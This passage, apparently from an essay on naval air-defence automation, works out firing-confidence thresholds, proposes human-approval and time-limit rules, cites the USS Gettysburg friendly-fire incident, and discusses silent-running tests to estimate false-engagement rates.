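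How confident a machine should be before it fires depends on what else protects the ship. Suppose destroying an airliner and losing the ship are equally bad, and there is no time to ask a human. If any missile that gets past the interceptors is certain to sink the ship, the machine should fire when it is more than 50% confident that the target is a missile. If Phalanx and decoys stop 80% of those missiles, the expected harm from not firing at a real missile falls to a fifth, and the threshold rises to 83%.

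Several rules should apply regardless of the machine's confidence. It should not fire without human approval at anything slower or higher than the limits in the first two rows. A separate receiver should listen for the signals airliners broadcast, and any match should send the case to a person. An enemy could fake the signal, so a match alone should not mark an object as safe. Automatic mode should switch off after ten minutes unless the captain renews it, because a setting that suits a missile raid is dangerous an hour later.

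Human approval does not guarantee that the decision to fire is correct. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. Both aviators ejected safely. Crews need the same test with planted errors as surgeons do, in drills where some of the apparent missiles are friendly jets or climbing airliners and the correct response is to hold fire.

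Silent running, in which the software records what it would do but cannot fire, could supply much of the missing evidence about airliners. To support a rate below 1 false engagement in 100,000 civilian flights, the software would have to label about 300,000 flights without once choosing to fire. Ten ships that each track 300 flights a day would collect that many in 100 days, but the same scheduled flights would recur, making the sample less varied. Measuring how often the software misses real threats requires live tests against target drones. Until a navy has both sets of results, the evidence supports automatic fire only at fast objects just above the sea, for minutes at a time, with an operator watching who has practised stopping the system from firing.
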